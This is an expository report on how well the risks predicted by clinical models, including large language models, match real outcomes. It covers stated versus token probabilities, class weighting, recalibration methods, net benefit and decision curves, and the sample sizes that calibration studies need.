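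Recorded outcomes depend on the treatment patients received. Suppose 100 patients would each have a 40% risk of dying without treatment, treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat them all. About 20 die, so a model that predicts a 20% risk for each patient is well calibrated against the records. If a hospital then withheld the treatment because of the 20% prediction, about 40 of 100 similar patients would die.

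Live use also makes calibration harder to interpret, because staff may act on the predictions. If a warning leads doctors to treat patients who would otherwise have died, fewer of the predicted deaths occur and the O:E ratio falls, as it would if the model had begun to overestimate risk. A silent trial removes this ambiguity by running the model on new patients without showing staff its predictions, although the patients still receive their usual treatment.

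## Experiments on obtaining, training and correcting the probability

Retrospective tests usually compare different models on different patients, so they rarely show why one model's predicted risks are far too high and another's are about right. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the patients or questions the same and change one thing, such as how they get the probability, train the model or correct its output.

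### Stated numbers, token probabilities and sampled answers

In 2024, Gu and colleagues tested six open-weight models on five datasets of medical questions with two possible answers. They compared the percentages the models wrote with the probabilities of the answer tokens. Token probabilities had the higher AUROC and AUPRC, with one exception. The gap was wider for small models, and the AUPRC gap was also wider for datasets where one answer was much rarer than the other. Models sometimes wrote a probability below 50% for the answer they had just chosen.

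The study measured reliability with AUROC and AUPRC, so its results show that token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but not that they were better calibrated. For most models, both kinds of probability were close to 0 or 1 even when the answer was wrong, which suggests that both were overconfident.

Later work that measured calibration did not find one method that was consistently best. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The model's average ECE was 0.235 for stated confidence, 0.283 for token probabilities and 0.296 for the share of four sampled answers that agreed. On one dataset the model stated only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% more than half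 the time.

They also tried to make the stated numbers finer by averaging over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4 for the tens digit, that digit contributes 86 instead of 90. This raised the number of distinct values on each dataset from 12 or fewer to at least 630. AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, but ECE was almost unchanged at 0.234.

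One reason for the conflicting results is that a token's probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five models had already given to general-knowledge questions and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a confidence. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed which method had the lower ECE. The study concerns confidence in answers, but the probability of "yes" to a question about a patient's death also depends on the preceding text.

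### Comparisons on patients

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* that next-word probability is not a pre-test probability, which is a doctor's estimate of the chance of a disease before seeing a test result. The paper is an earlier version of the study of sepsis, heart failure and abnormal heart rhythm described at the start of this report.

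In a test of two models on 660 hospital patients, average AUROC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated percentages, so neither ranked patients better than chance. The token probabilities were all close to one third, so their ECE was mostly the gap between one third and the prevalence. It was 0.07 for sepsis, which 43% of patients had, and 0.21 to 0.25 for heart failure, which 11% had. For sepsis, the token probabilities had a lower ECE than XGBoost trained on the same patients (0.09), although they carried no useful information about who was ill.

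The stated percentages had an ECE of 0.25 to 0.77. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, one model's ECE for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Sex cannot be informative enough about heart failure to explain this drop, so the new wording more likely moved the model's usual answer close to the prevalence. A third method, training XGBoost on the language model's internal representation of each patient, had an ECE of 0.05 to 0.13.

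Newer models can rank patients well by token probability, as Qwen3.5-9B did for death in hospital, but its risks were still far too high.

Jang and colleagues compared the methods on 3,228 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. Without written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b stated the same risk of death for 37% of patients, and seven values covered 75% of patients. Its token probabilities took 1,375 different values. Because reasoning pushes token probabilities toward 0 or 1, they then compared the stated risk with the share of sampled responses that predicted death. The share had a higher AUPRC only when they sampled about 30 responses per patient, which takes about 30 times as much computation as asking once.

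The paper also gives calibration results for separate runs on the same patients. The share of 10 sampled responses had an ECE of 0.236 and a Brier score of 0.211, while the stated number had an ECE of 0.244 and a Brier score of 0.174. Both Brier scores were worse than the roughly 0.115 expected from predicting the death rate of about 13% for every patient. Asking the model to weigh the evidence for both survival and death reduced the ECE of the sampled share from 0.236 to 0.205. For Qwen3-14B, the same instruction reduced it only from 0.583 to 0.575.

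### One model and four prompts

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, 2026) asked ChatGPT to estimate the risk of death in hospital for 435 intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage, 86 of whom (20%) died. They used the web version, running GPT-5.3 Instant, and gave it 18 measurements per patient. They tried a plain prompt, one with example patients, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one combining the last two. XGBoost, trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.913.

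| Prompt | AUROC | Patients flagged at a cut-off of 50% | Share of flagged patients who died | Cut-off that best balances sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.874 | 237 | 35% | 0.86 |
| Examples | 0.861 | 301 | 28% | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.868 | 200 | 39% | 0.88 |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 192 | 40% | 0.74 |

The counts and shares follow from the published sensitivity and specificity. AUROC barely changed between prompts, but the number of flagged patients varied by more than 100. The balanced cut-off for XGBoost was 0.16.

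Kuo and colleagues did not analyse calibration and caution that their results are not direct evidence of miscalibration, but their figures are enough to show it. With the plain prompt, 149 patients had a stated risk of about 86% or more, and 65 of them (44%) died. Across all patients, the average stated risk must have been at least 39%, about twice the overall death rate.

The effect of the example patients is hard to interpret because all of them had died, which probably raised the predicted risks. The researchers also submitted all 435 patients together, so the predicted risk for one patient may have depended on the others in the list.

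### Why weighting the rare event inflates risks

Developers who train a model on outcomes often give extra weight to patients who had the event, because otherwise few patients get a predicted risk above 50%. The effect on calibration follows from the training objective. The usual objective is log loss, the measure called negative log-likelihood in the CURA results. Suppose each event counts w times as much as a non-event. For a patient whose true risk is q, the expected loss from predicting p is:

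−[w × q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the prediction with the lowest expected loss:

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

The predicted odds are therefore w times the true odds. Developers usually set w to the number of patients without the event divided by the number with it, so that the two groups have equal total weight. As *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) explains, the model then estimates the risk in an imaginary population where half the patients have the event.

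In the 1,000-patient example, w would be 926 / 74, or 12.5. A model with Model A's information would then predict 20%, 58% and 89% for the three groups. These are close to Model B's 20%, 50% and 90%, so Model B looks very much like a model trained with balanced weights.

If w is known, the error can be reversed without any patient outcomes:

q = p / [p + w × (1 − p)]

This is the same as subtracting ln(w) from the log-odds. With w = 12.5, it changes Model B's risks to 2.0%, 7.4% and 41.8%.

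*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) tested an equivalent correction on a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Fewer than 2% of the 112,120 images were positive. In one version, positive images counted 99 times as much as negative ones. At that weight, an image with a true probability of 1% should get a score of 50%, and the scores closely followed the predicted curve. After the correction, they matched the observed pneumonia rates. The formula works only if training comes close to minimising the weighted loss, so the researchers averaged the predictions of several networks to get closer to that minimum. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) also concludes that a heavier weight moves the prediction that minimises the loss further from the true probability.

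Repeating or removing patients until half of the training data have the event works in the same way as weighting. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten clinical datasets with over 600,000 patients, using random oversampling (copying patients with the rarer outcome), random undersampling (discarding patients with the more common one) and SMOTE (creating artificial patients by interpolating between real ones). AUROC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

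The derivation predicts a calibration intercept of −ln(w) after balancing. The published intercepts mostly agree:

| Outcome and model | Event rate | Predicted intercept | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
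| Survival with sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.53 | +2.54 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 |

Most patients in the sepsis data survived, so balancing the classes made the predicted chance of survival too low. For coronary artery disease, oversampling left AUROC at 0.76 but raised the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201, about twice the null model's 0.099.

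The formula fails for oversampling in the last row, where the calibration slope also fell from 0.87 to 0.66. A flexible model can memorise copied patients, so that its errors are no longer a uniform shift. Results with SMOTE often didn't fit the pattern either. For undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost with SMOTE had an intercept of −1.81 and a slope of 0.82. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes simulations in which models trained without balancing were always at least as well calibrated as those trained with it, and recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration that balancing caused.

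People usually balance training data to catch more events at a 50% cut-off, but lowering the cut-off without balancing has the same effect. In the example, a balanced model gives a 50% risk to a patient whose true risk is 7.4%, so flagging patients at 50% with that model is the same as flagging them at a true risk of 7.4%.

### Training with a proper score

Unweighted log loss is strictly proper, like the Brier score. For a patient with a 10% risk, the expected loss is 0.33 for a prediction of 10%, 0.47 for 1% and 0.69 for 50%. Fine-tuning a language model to give the right answer token automatically trains that token's probability with log loss.

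Developers cannot train a written percentage in the same way. Jang and colleagues point out that medical records contain outcomes, not true probabilities, so the model has no correct number to copy. If developers used the outcome as the target, the model would learn to write only 0% and 100%. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, because the model writes a number and then receives a reward based on what happened to the patient.

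*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* tested this method with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers split each of 702 MIMIC-III admissions at a random moment before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the earlier notes and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, then answered them from the later notes. This produced 6,900 questions, and the answer to about a quarter of them was "yes".

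For each training question, gpt-oss-120b wrote out its reasoning four times, each time ending with a probability p. The reward was log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. Training changed only a small set of parameters added to the model.

| Model, 500 test questions | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.699 | 0.127 | 0.1994 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.799 | 0.040 | 0.1453 |
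| GPT-5, prompted | 0.795 | 0.042 | 0.1457 |
| Same probability (24.8%) for every question | 0.5 | not reported | 0.1996 |

Before training, the model's Brier score was almost the same as that of a constant prediction, because its miscalibration cancelled out the benefit of its ranking. Training improved both calibration and ranking, and the Brier score fell by 27%, a large gain for a model whose original parameters did not change.

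The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is too small to distinguish from chance. If the researchers used ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 on 500 questions by chance, so both models' ECEs are consistent with perfect calibration. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The test set has about ten questions per admission, so it covers only about 50 admissions. A model's answers about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, so the 500 questions give less evidence than 500 independent ones would.

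The test also pools questions about drugs, procedures, infections and deaths, so a model could be well calibrated overall and still overstate the risk of death, if it understated the chance of something else. Gemini's answers determined both the rewards and the scores, and nobody checked them against doctors' judgements in the published test. All three researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs and trained the model with the company's own software, so they have a commercial interest in the result. An independent test on another hospital's records would be much stronger evidence.

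In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in two stages. In the first, the model learned from examples that argue for death, argue for survival and end with the correct answer. A stronger model wrote the arguments, and the researchers added extra examples of patients who died. In the second stage, the model learned from its own reasoning. The researchers used log loss to train the probability of its final answer, and a separate reward to encourage higher log-odds of death for patients who died than for patients who survived.

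The table compares its Brier scores with those of the null model, which were calculated from the published event rates. The outcome is sepsis in the P19 dataset and death in hospital in the others.

| Dataset | Event rate | Null model | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | 14.2% | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.089 |
| P19 | 4.0% | 0.039 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| MIMIC-III | 13.2% | 0.115 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
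| MIMIC-IV | 13.4% | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| eICU | 17.6% | 0.145 | 0.156 | 0.102 |

After the first stage, the model did worse than the null model on every dataset, although its average AUROC was 0.868. The second stage cut the average ECE from 0.180 to 0.038 but raised the average AUROC only to 0.873, so a team that tracked only AUROC would have seen little reason for that stage.

The first stage also trained the answer with log loss, so a proper score alone did not guarantee good calibration. The extra examples of patients with the event would have inflated the predicted risks. The model was trained on another model's arguments, which may differ from those it writes for a new patient. The second stage used a ranking reward as well as log loss, so its improvement can't be attributed to the proper score alone.

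### Methods of recalibration

Researchers mainly use four recalibration methods, which differ in how flexibly they can change the model's predicted risks. In the table, r is the model's predicted risk.

| Method | Corrected risk | Fitted numbers | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Log-odds = logit(r) / T | 1 | None |
| Platt scaling | Log-odds = a + b × logit(r) | 2 | None if b is above 0 |
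| Beta calibration | Log-odds = c + a × ln(r) − b × ln(1 − r) | 3 | None if a and b are above 0 |
| Isotonic regression | Event rates of groups, merged until they never fall | Depends on the data | Can create ties |

Platt scaling on the log-odds, also called logistic recalibration, corrects the predicted risks using the same regression that gives the calibration slope. Beta calibration is more flexible because it can stretch low and high risks by different amounts. Isotonic regression uses the merging procedure from the CORP decomposition and can follow any rising curve, but it needs more patients to do so reliably.

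Applied to Model B in the 1,000-patient example, the four methods give:

| | Low group | Middle group | High group | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 20% | 50% | 90% | 330 |
| Temperature scaling (T = 0.78) | 14% | 50% | 94% | 295 |
| Platt scaling (a = −2.43, b = 0.95) | 2.3% | 8.1% | 41.5% | 74 |
| Beta calibration or isotonic regression | 2% | 10% | 40% | 74 |

Temperature scaling hardly helps, because it can only spread risks out from 50% or pull them towards it. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, which stay at 0 at any temperature T, so the middle group keeps a predicted risk of 50% although its event rate is 10%. The method suits a model that is too confident in both directions, but it cannot fix risks that are too high on average.

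Platt scaling lowers Model B's ECE from 0.256 to 0.007 and its Brier score from 0.135 to 0.056. But it gives the middle group a predicted risk of 8.1%, although 20 of its 200 patients (10%) have the event. With a treatment threshold of 10%, doctors would not treat this group, so an average error of less than one percentage point can still change the treatment of a fifth of the patients. Beta calibration gets the risks exactly right here because it fits three parameters to three groups and the example has no random variation. It would not be exact on real patients.

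### Recalibrating with very few patients

In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, two researchers at the company TinyPred compared Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration when outcome data were scarce. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to predict death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to lymph nodes, and which of two types of acute leukaemia a patient had. They put 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes in the prompt, asked for a one-word answer about a new patient, and calculated the risk from the probability of that answer. They tested each setting on about 400 other patients.

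With 10 example patients, the language models ranked new patients with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94, better than conventional models trained on the same 10. But their raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and needed correcting. The researchers fitted each correction on the same 10 to 50 example patients, leaving out one at a time so that the model never saw the outcome it was predicting.

All three methods lowered the Brier score to about that of the best conventional models. The comparison slightly favors the language models, because the researchers trained the logistic regression and tree-based models with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which inflates its predicted risk, and did not recalibrate those models.

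The methods differed more on net benefit, which counts patients correctly treated and subtracts a penalty for those treated unnecessarily. For gastric cancer and leukaemia, Platt scaling gave a lower net benefit than no correction, because it squeezed every patient's risk into a narrow range where a doctor's threshold could no longer separate patients well. Isotonic regression and beta calibration both did better. The researchers preferred beta calibration because isotonic regression gave some patients the same predicted risk, which slightly lowered AUROC.

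A correction can improve the Brier score while reducing net benefit. In a variation on the 1,000-patient example, a model gives the high group a risk of 99.9% and everyone else 0.1%, and its Brier score is 0.094. Correcting these risks to 20% and 6% lowers the score to 0.061 and makes the average risk exactly right. But if the treatment threshold is 25%, doctors who would have treated the high group, where 40% have the event, now treat nobody.

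Corrections based on so few patients are also unstable. A set of 10 could include only one patient with the rarer type of leukaemia, or only one who died of sepsis, and the calibration curves varied widely depending on which patients the researchers drew. They chose beta calibration after seeing the test results, so its advantage may be smaller on new data.

### Does recalibration make the choice of measure unimportant?

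Some researchers might reasonably argue that a paper needs to report only AUROC, because any hospital can correct the risks later. This argument is strongest when the model and prompt stay fixed, the hospital has many recorded events, and outcomes are known within days or weeks. Lee and colleagues' correction removed most of MedJev's calibration error for death in hospital, which supports the argument.

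Many hospitals do not meet those conditions. Correcting the risks requires data from local patients who had the event, and rare events take a long time to accumulate. For a 10-year risk of heart disease, the outcomes of today's patients will not be known until the 2030s. Until a hospital has enough outcomes, its doctors would be using uncorrected risks.

A correction may also fail at another hospital. If the hospitals differ only in prevalence, multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones is enough. For example, if the 1,000-patient example had ten times as many patients without the event, dividing Model A's odds by 10 would restore perfect calibration, and a risk of 10% would become 1.1%. But hospitals usually differ in other ways too. Adjusting for prevalence could not have made the Regensburg correction of ClaMPAPP, the appendicitis system, work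 in Düsseldorf.

A correction fitted to a language model's answers to one prompt can be wrong for another. In the haemorrhage study, 28% to 40% of the patients with a stated risk above 50% died, depending on the prompt. ChatGPT's web version did not show exactly which model was running, so a hospital that relied on it might not know when its correction had gone out of date.

Recalibration cannot improve a poor ranking either. In Gao and colleagues' study, the best possible correction of the token probabilities would give every patient a risk close to the prevalence. Correcting the risks that gpt-oss-120b wrote out would still leave the 37% of patients who received the same number with the same risk.

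The correction itself also needs to be checked. AUROC cannot show whether it worked, and in the small-sample study the Brier score was better for corrections that made treatment decisions worse. A hospital that plans to recalibrate therefore needs a reliability diagram and a measure of the resulting decisions, both calculated on patients whose data it did not use to fit the correction.

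## Decision analysis and a procedure for measuring calibration in a clinical study

A reliability diagram shows how far predicted risks are from event rates, but not how much harm the errors do, which depends on what doctors do with the risks. Net benefit measures the value of those decisions at a given decision threshold.

### The threshold as a ratio of harm to benefit

Suppose a treatment gives a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise have the event, and does harm H to a patient who would not. The harm can include side effects, cost and worry. For a patient with risk p, the expected gain from treatment is p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile if this is positive, which means:

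p / (1 − p) > H / B

The decision threshold t is the risk at which the expected benefit and expected harm of treatment are equal, so t = H / (H + B), where H is the harm of treating a patient who does not need it and B is the benefit of treating one who does. Choosing a threshold means judging how much worse it is to miss a patient who needs treatment than to treat one who does not. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) expresses this judgement as the number of false positives that doctors would accept for each true positive. At a threshold of 15%, H / B is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18, so doctors would accept up to 17 unnecessary treatments for every 3 necessary ones.

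Reasonable doctors can disagree about the threshold. For ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in several countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, while one who chooses 40% accepts up to 1.5.

### Net benefit

If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at or above t, the total gain is TP × B − FP × H. Here TP is the number of treated patients who would have had the event (true positives) and FP is the number who would not (false positives). Dividing by B and by the number of patients N, and replacing H / B with t / (1 − t), gives the net benefit:

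Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence of the event, which a model reaches if doctors using it treat every patient with the event and nobody else.

In the 1,000-patient example, the two models lead to very different decisions at a 15% threshold:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.82 |
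| Patients treated | 100 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 40 | 74 |
| False positives | 60 | 926 |
| Net benefit | 0.040 − 0.060 × 0.176 = 0.029 | 0.074 − 0.926 × 0.176 = −0.089 |

For every 1,000 patients, using Model A is as beneficial as treating 29 who need treatment and none who don't. Model B's lowest predicted risk is 20%, so doctors who use it end up treating everybody, which is worse than treating no one.

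Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula in a way that makes the link to calibration clearer. If s is the share of patients treated, then:

Net benefit = s / (1 − t) × (event rate among treated patients − t)

A model therefore beats treating no one only if the event rate among treated patients is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone only if the event rate among untreated patients is below it. For Model A, these rates are 40% and 3.8%, so it meets both conditions at the 15% threshold.

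Readers can often apply these conditions to published results. In the brain-haemorrhage study, ChatGPT with the plain prompt gave 237 of 435 patients a risk of death of at least 50%, and 35% of them died. That is below 50%, so the net benefit at a 50% threshold is negative, about −0.16. The other three prompts do not meet the conditions either. NYUTron, the readmission model, meets them at a 7% threshold, because about a fifth of the patients it flagged were readmitted, compared with fewer than 4% of the others.

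### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with extra lines for treating everyone and treating no one. These are the values for Models A, B and C at five points on the curve:

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| 8% | −0.007 | 0.039 | −0.007 | 0.035 |
| 15% | −0.089 | 0.029 | −0.089 | 0.029 |
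| 30% | −0.323 | 0.014 | −0.043 | 0.014 |
| 45% | −0.684 | 0 | −0.136 | −0.009 |

Model C predicts risks of 0.5%, 6% and 58.5% for groups whose true risks are 2%, 10% and 40%. At thresholds of 5%, 15% and 30% it is as useful as Model A, because every group's predicted risk is on the same side of the threshold as its true risk. It loses net benefit at 8%, where doctors who follow it wrongly leave the middle group untreated, and at 45%, where they wrongly treat the high-risk group.

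Miscalibration therefore matters most near the threshold. At a threshold of 15%, Model C's error of 18.5 percentage points for the high group changes no decision. At a threshold of 8%, its error of 4 points for the middle group changes the treatment of 200 patients. Large errors far from the threshold still matter to patients who ask about their own risk.

Hoessly explains that overestimated risks tend to make a model worse than treating no one when the threshold is above the prevalence, as with Model B at a 15% threshold, while underestimated risks tend to make it worse than treating everyone when the threshold is below the prevalence. For example, if all of Model A's risks were divided by 10, the highest would be 4%. Doctors using a 5% threshold would then treat no one and lose the net benefit of 0.025 that they could get by treating everyone.

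*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls a model clinically harmful if there is any threshold at which it does worse than the better of these two strategies. Model C is harmful by that definition because of its result at 45%. The definition is strict, since clinicians might never use a threshold of 45% for this decision. Van Calster and colleagues recommend drawing the curve only over thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable.

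Their results for ADNEX show that substantial miscalibration can have little effect on net benefit. Its predicted odds of cancer were less than half the true odds, yet recalibration raised net benefit at the 10% threshold only from 0.443 to 0.444. The corrected model detected more cancers but also flagged more benign tumours, which almost offset the gain. Operating extensively on every woman would have given a net benefit of 0.428, slightly lower than either version of the model.

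A related measure, *expected cost*, also weighs the two kinds of error but lets researchers pick whichever cut-off gives the lowest value. For ADNEX, with missed cancers weighted nine times as heavily as unnecessary operations, the best cut-off was 6% before recalibration and 15% afterwards, but the expected cost was the same. Expected cost therefore cannot detect miscalibration that a different cut-off would fix, whereas net benefit can because it applies the doctor's threshold directly to the predicted risk.

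Decision curves can also show small gains that other measures miss. *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes* (2026) tests whether information that a language model extracts from notes helps predict which patients will do badly after doctors remove a breathing tube. The Brier score was about 0.14 with or without this information. At thresholds from 17% to 22%, net benefit was about 0.01 higher with it, equivalent to one more correctly identified patient per 100. There was little difference at other thresholds, so the gain is useful only to doctors whose threshold is in that range.

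### The STRATOS recommendations

In December 2025, the STRATOS group published its guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The group judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no wrong set of risks has a better expected value than the true risks. It should also either describe only statistical performance or correctly weigh the consequences of errors.

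Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and the F1 score met neither. Every classification measure, including accuracy, was improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 50% or the prevalence. AUPRC failed the second criterion.

The group recommends four items as essential:

- AUROC, for discrimination.
- A calibration plot, preferably smoothed and with confidence intervals.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve.
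- A plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the event.

Models A and B would have the same AUROC, but each of the other three measures would show that Model B's predicted risks are too high.

Van Calster and colleagues rate ECE, ICI and the Brier score "not inadvisable, but not essential either". They object that ECE and ICI do not show the direction or pattern of the errors. They accept the Brier score as a valid measure but prefer to assess discrimination and calibration separately. They give the O:E ratio and the calibration intercept and slope the same rating, because each covers only part of calibration.

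They also warn that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model is ready for use. Only a measure of clinical utility assesses whether decisions would improve, and even a good decision curve is calculated from past records, not from a trial of what doctors do with the model.

### The case for single numbers

Machine-learning researchers usually report one or two numbers for many models. Lee and colleagues, for example, listed AUROC, AUPRC, ECE and the Brier score as their measures for binary patient outcomes. Their main table reports 35 pairs of AUROC and ECE, covering seven model versions on five outcomes. Ranking 35 reliability diagrams by eye would be impractical, and different readers would rank them differently.

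There are other good arguments for single numbers. Developers need one to choose automatically between hundreds of versions during training. A general benchmark isn't tied to a particular doctor or treatment, so it has no natural threshold for net benefit. Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that a single summary makes comparisons between models more objective.

ECE is an especially poor measure for ranking models. The null model has a better ECE than Model C (0 versus 0.037) but is less useful at a 15% treatment threshold, where doctors using it would treat nobody, for a net benefit of 0. Model C's net benefit at that threshold is 0.029.

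The Brier score puts Model C ahead of the null model, because it also rewards separating patients. Its weakness is that it averages over every possible threshold. A patient without the event who has a predicted risk p is a false positive at every threshold up to p, and a patient with the event is a false negative at every threshold above it. Adding up the weighted errors gives an exact relationship:

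Brier score = 2 × average over all t from 0 to 1 of [(1 − t) × (prevalence − net benefit at t)]

The Brier score thus counts losses at a threshold of 90% as well as at 10%. For ADNEX, the thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable cover only about a third of the range that the score includes. A model's Brier score can improve when no real decision changes, or even when a real decision gets worse, as happened with some recalibrated language models in the small-sample study of sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia.

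The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because they have different tasks. Van Calster and colleagues wrote about validating a model for medical use, and say that proper overall measures such as the Brier score are more convenient for comparing models. A sensible compromise is to use a strictly proper score to narrow many models to a few, then report the full STRATOS set for those few. ECE is useful for describing each finalist but is a poor way to choose them.

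### How many events a study needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. Researchers still use this rule. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain* (2026) describes a study of liver-cancer patients that planned to validate its model on at least 400 people, a quarter of whom were expected to have the event, which would give 100 events.

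Current guidance replaces the rule with a calculation for each model. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to choose how narrow the confidence interval for each measure should be and then work out how many patients that requires. They must supply the expected event rate, AUROC and spread of predicted risks, usually from the original study of the model. The free R and Stata program pmvalsampsize does the calculation.

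Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, which happened to 43% of patients.

| Measure | Patients needed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 949 | 408 |
| AUROC | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit, 10% threshold | 38 | 16 |
| Standardised net benefit, 30% threshold | 407 | 175 |

Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by prevalence. The study needs 949 patients, the largest number in the table, because calibration requires that many. Under the old rules, a team would have stopped at 233 patients (100 events) or 466 (200 events).

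Riley and colleagues simulated repeated studies of a perfectly calibrated model to show how sample size affects the precision of calibration curves. Curves from different studies were typically 20 to 25 percentage points apart with 100 events, 15 to 20 with 200, and 5 to 15 with 408. Increasing the sample to 918 events narrowed the spread only to 5 to 10 points, and they considered that increase hard to justify. If a study cannot estimate calibration precisely across the whole range of predicted risk, they advise making sure that it does so near the decision threshold.

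The number of events matters most when events are rare. The standard error of the logarithm of the O:E ratio is:

√[(1 − prevalence) / number of events]

With 100 events and a low prevalence, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% below the estimate to 22% above it. Narrowing it to about 10% either way takes roughly 400 events, or about 16,000 patients at the 2.6% death rate in Lee and colleagues' test. The calibration slope needs fewer events in the 1,000-patient example, where an interval 0.3 wide for Model A would take about 115 events among 1,560 patients.

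These calculations treat the model's expected performance as known, although the study is meant to measure it. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, instead give each expected value a range of uncertainty. Researchers can then choose a sample size that has, for example, a 90% chance of producing an interval as narrow as they want. For net benefit, the method estimates the chance that the study will correctly identify whether using the model, treating everyone or treating no one is best. In their COVID-19 example, identifying the best strategy required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. A small study may therefore be enough to decide whether a model is worth using at one threshold, but too small to show that its predicted risks are accurate.

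### A procedure for a language-model study

The steps below apply to a study that tests a language model's predicted risks against recorded outcomes.

1. Fix the prompt, the exact model version and the way of getting a probability before scoring any test patients. Each of these can change the risks without changing the ranking much, as the four prompts in the brain-haemorrhage study did. Lee and colleagues froze their inference code, published its temperature settings and checked that their local copy gave exactly the same probabilities as the server. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing the protocol in advance, which stops researchers from trying many prompts and reporting the best one.

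A study should ask the model for a risk and apply the decision threshold outside the model, because the model's own decisions may not correctly reflect how much worse one kind of error is than the other. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports a test in which researchers gave four models this ratio, varying it from 20:1 to 1:20, and asked them to label 768 patients as high or low risk for diabetes. They tried three phrasings with each model, and the labels responded correctly to the ratio in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing.

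2. State the event, the time of prediction, the prevalence and the decision threshold. Readers need the prevalence to calculate the null model's score and to judge whether an ECE is small. The threshold should come from clinicians and patients weighing benefits and harms. Many papers instead choose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. This treats the two as equally important, which is rarely true in medicine. If opinions differ, give a range, as the ADNEX researchers did.

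3. Plan the sample by the number of events, using the calculation that Riley and colleagues describe. Too few events can make a well-calibrated model look bad or hide a serious error. If the records already exist and the sample cannot grow, use the same formulas to work out how precise the results will be. Allow for missing data too. If 5% of patients will have no usable prediction, perhaps because the model refused to answer, a study that needs 949 patients should include 999.

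4. Report results for both the raw and the recalibrated risks, and fit the recalibration on separate patients. The raw results show what a hospital without outcome data would get, and the recalibrated results show what it could achieve with them. Fitting and testing on the same patients makes the correction look better than it is.

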